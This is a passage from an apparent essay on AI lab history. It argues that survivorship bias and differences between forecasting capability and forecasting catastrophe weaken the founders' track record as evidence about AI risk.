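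### Labs that bet on something else

The labs' success does not by itself show that their founders had unusually good judgement, because a company counts as a frontier lab only if it trains some of the most capable models of its time. Companies that bet on a method that failed are left out, however confident and intelligent their founders were.

Suppose twenty AI companies are founded in the same year. Each picks one of five research methods at random, four companies end up with each method, and only one method works. Ten years later, the founders of the four successful companies have all believed in the right method from the start. Anyone who interviewed only those four would be impressed by their foresight. But among all twenty founders, one in five was right, the same rate that guessing would produce.

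Measurements at Baidu and OpenAI gave the real founders reason to expect more from larger models. But good evidence was not enough to put a company at the frontier. Baidu saw the pattern as early as anyone, yet it is not one of the three labs in this history. DeepMind began with a different bet and is one of the three. Money, computing power and a willingness to change course must have mattered as well.

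The same selection affects the founders' views on danger. People who believed in 2015 that AGI was possible but far too dangerous for anyone to build did not found labs to build it, so nearly all founders of frontier labs will think building AGI is justified, whether or not it is. A fair test of the founders' judgement would have to include these people and the founders of labs that failed, but nobody has kept a list of either group.

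### Being right about capability

The founders' record on capability is also weaker evidence about their judgement of risk than one might expect. Amodei came to believe in scaling by training larger networks and seeing the results, and the next experiment could have shown him within weeks if he was wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated that kind of test thousands of times, so their researchers have had many chances to correct their intuitions about capability.

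Nobody has been able to practise forecasting human extinction in this way. Legg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to fear AI largely by reasoning about machines that did not exist. Legg's estimate of the risk spanned a factor of ten, and Amodei's hardly moved between 2022 and 2025. Either man could be right, but we can't tell from any result so far whether he forecasts this risk better than a person who says 1%.

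Forecasting AI progress and judging the risk of catastrophe also require different knowledge. A physicist who is good at extrapolating a loss curve may have no special insight into how governments would react to a dangerous model, or whether companies would agree to stop. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is over those questions. So people who underestimated AI's progress may still be right that the risk is small.

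The case for dismissing the danger because AGI was a century away has become much weaker since 2020. The argument that people would notice and correct dangerous behaviour has weakened less, although OpenAI took a week to learn about the Hugging Face break-in, which counts against it.

A few of the founders' beliefs about risk have dates attached. In 2023 Legg gave 70% odds that researchers would know by 2028 how to make AGI behave as intended. He also gave even odds that AGI would exist by 2028, so it may soon be possible to check both forecasts.
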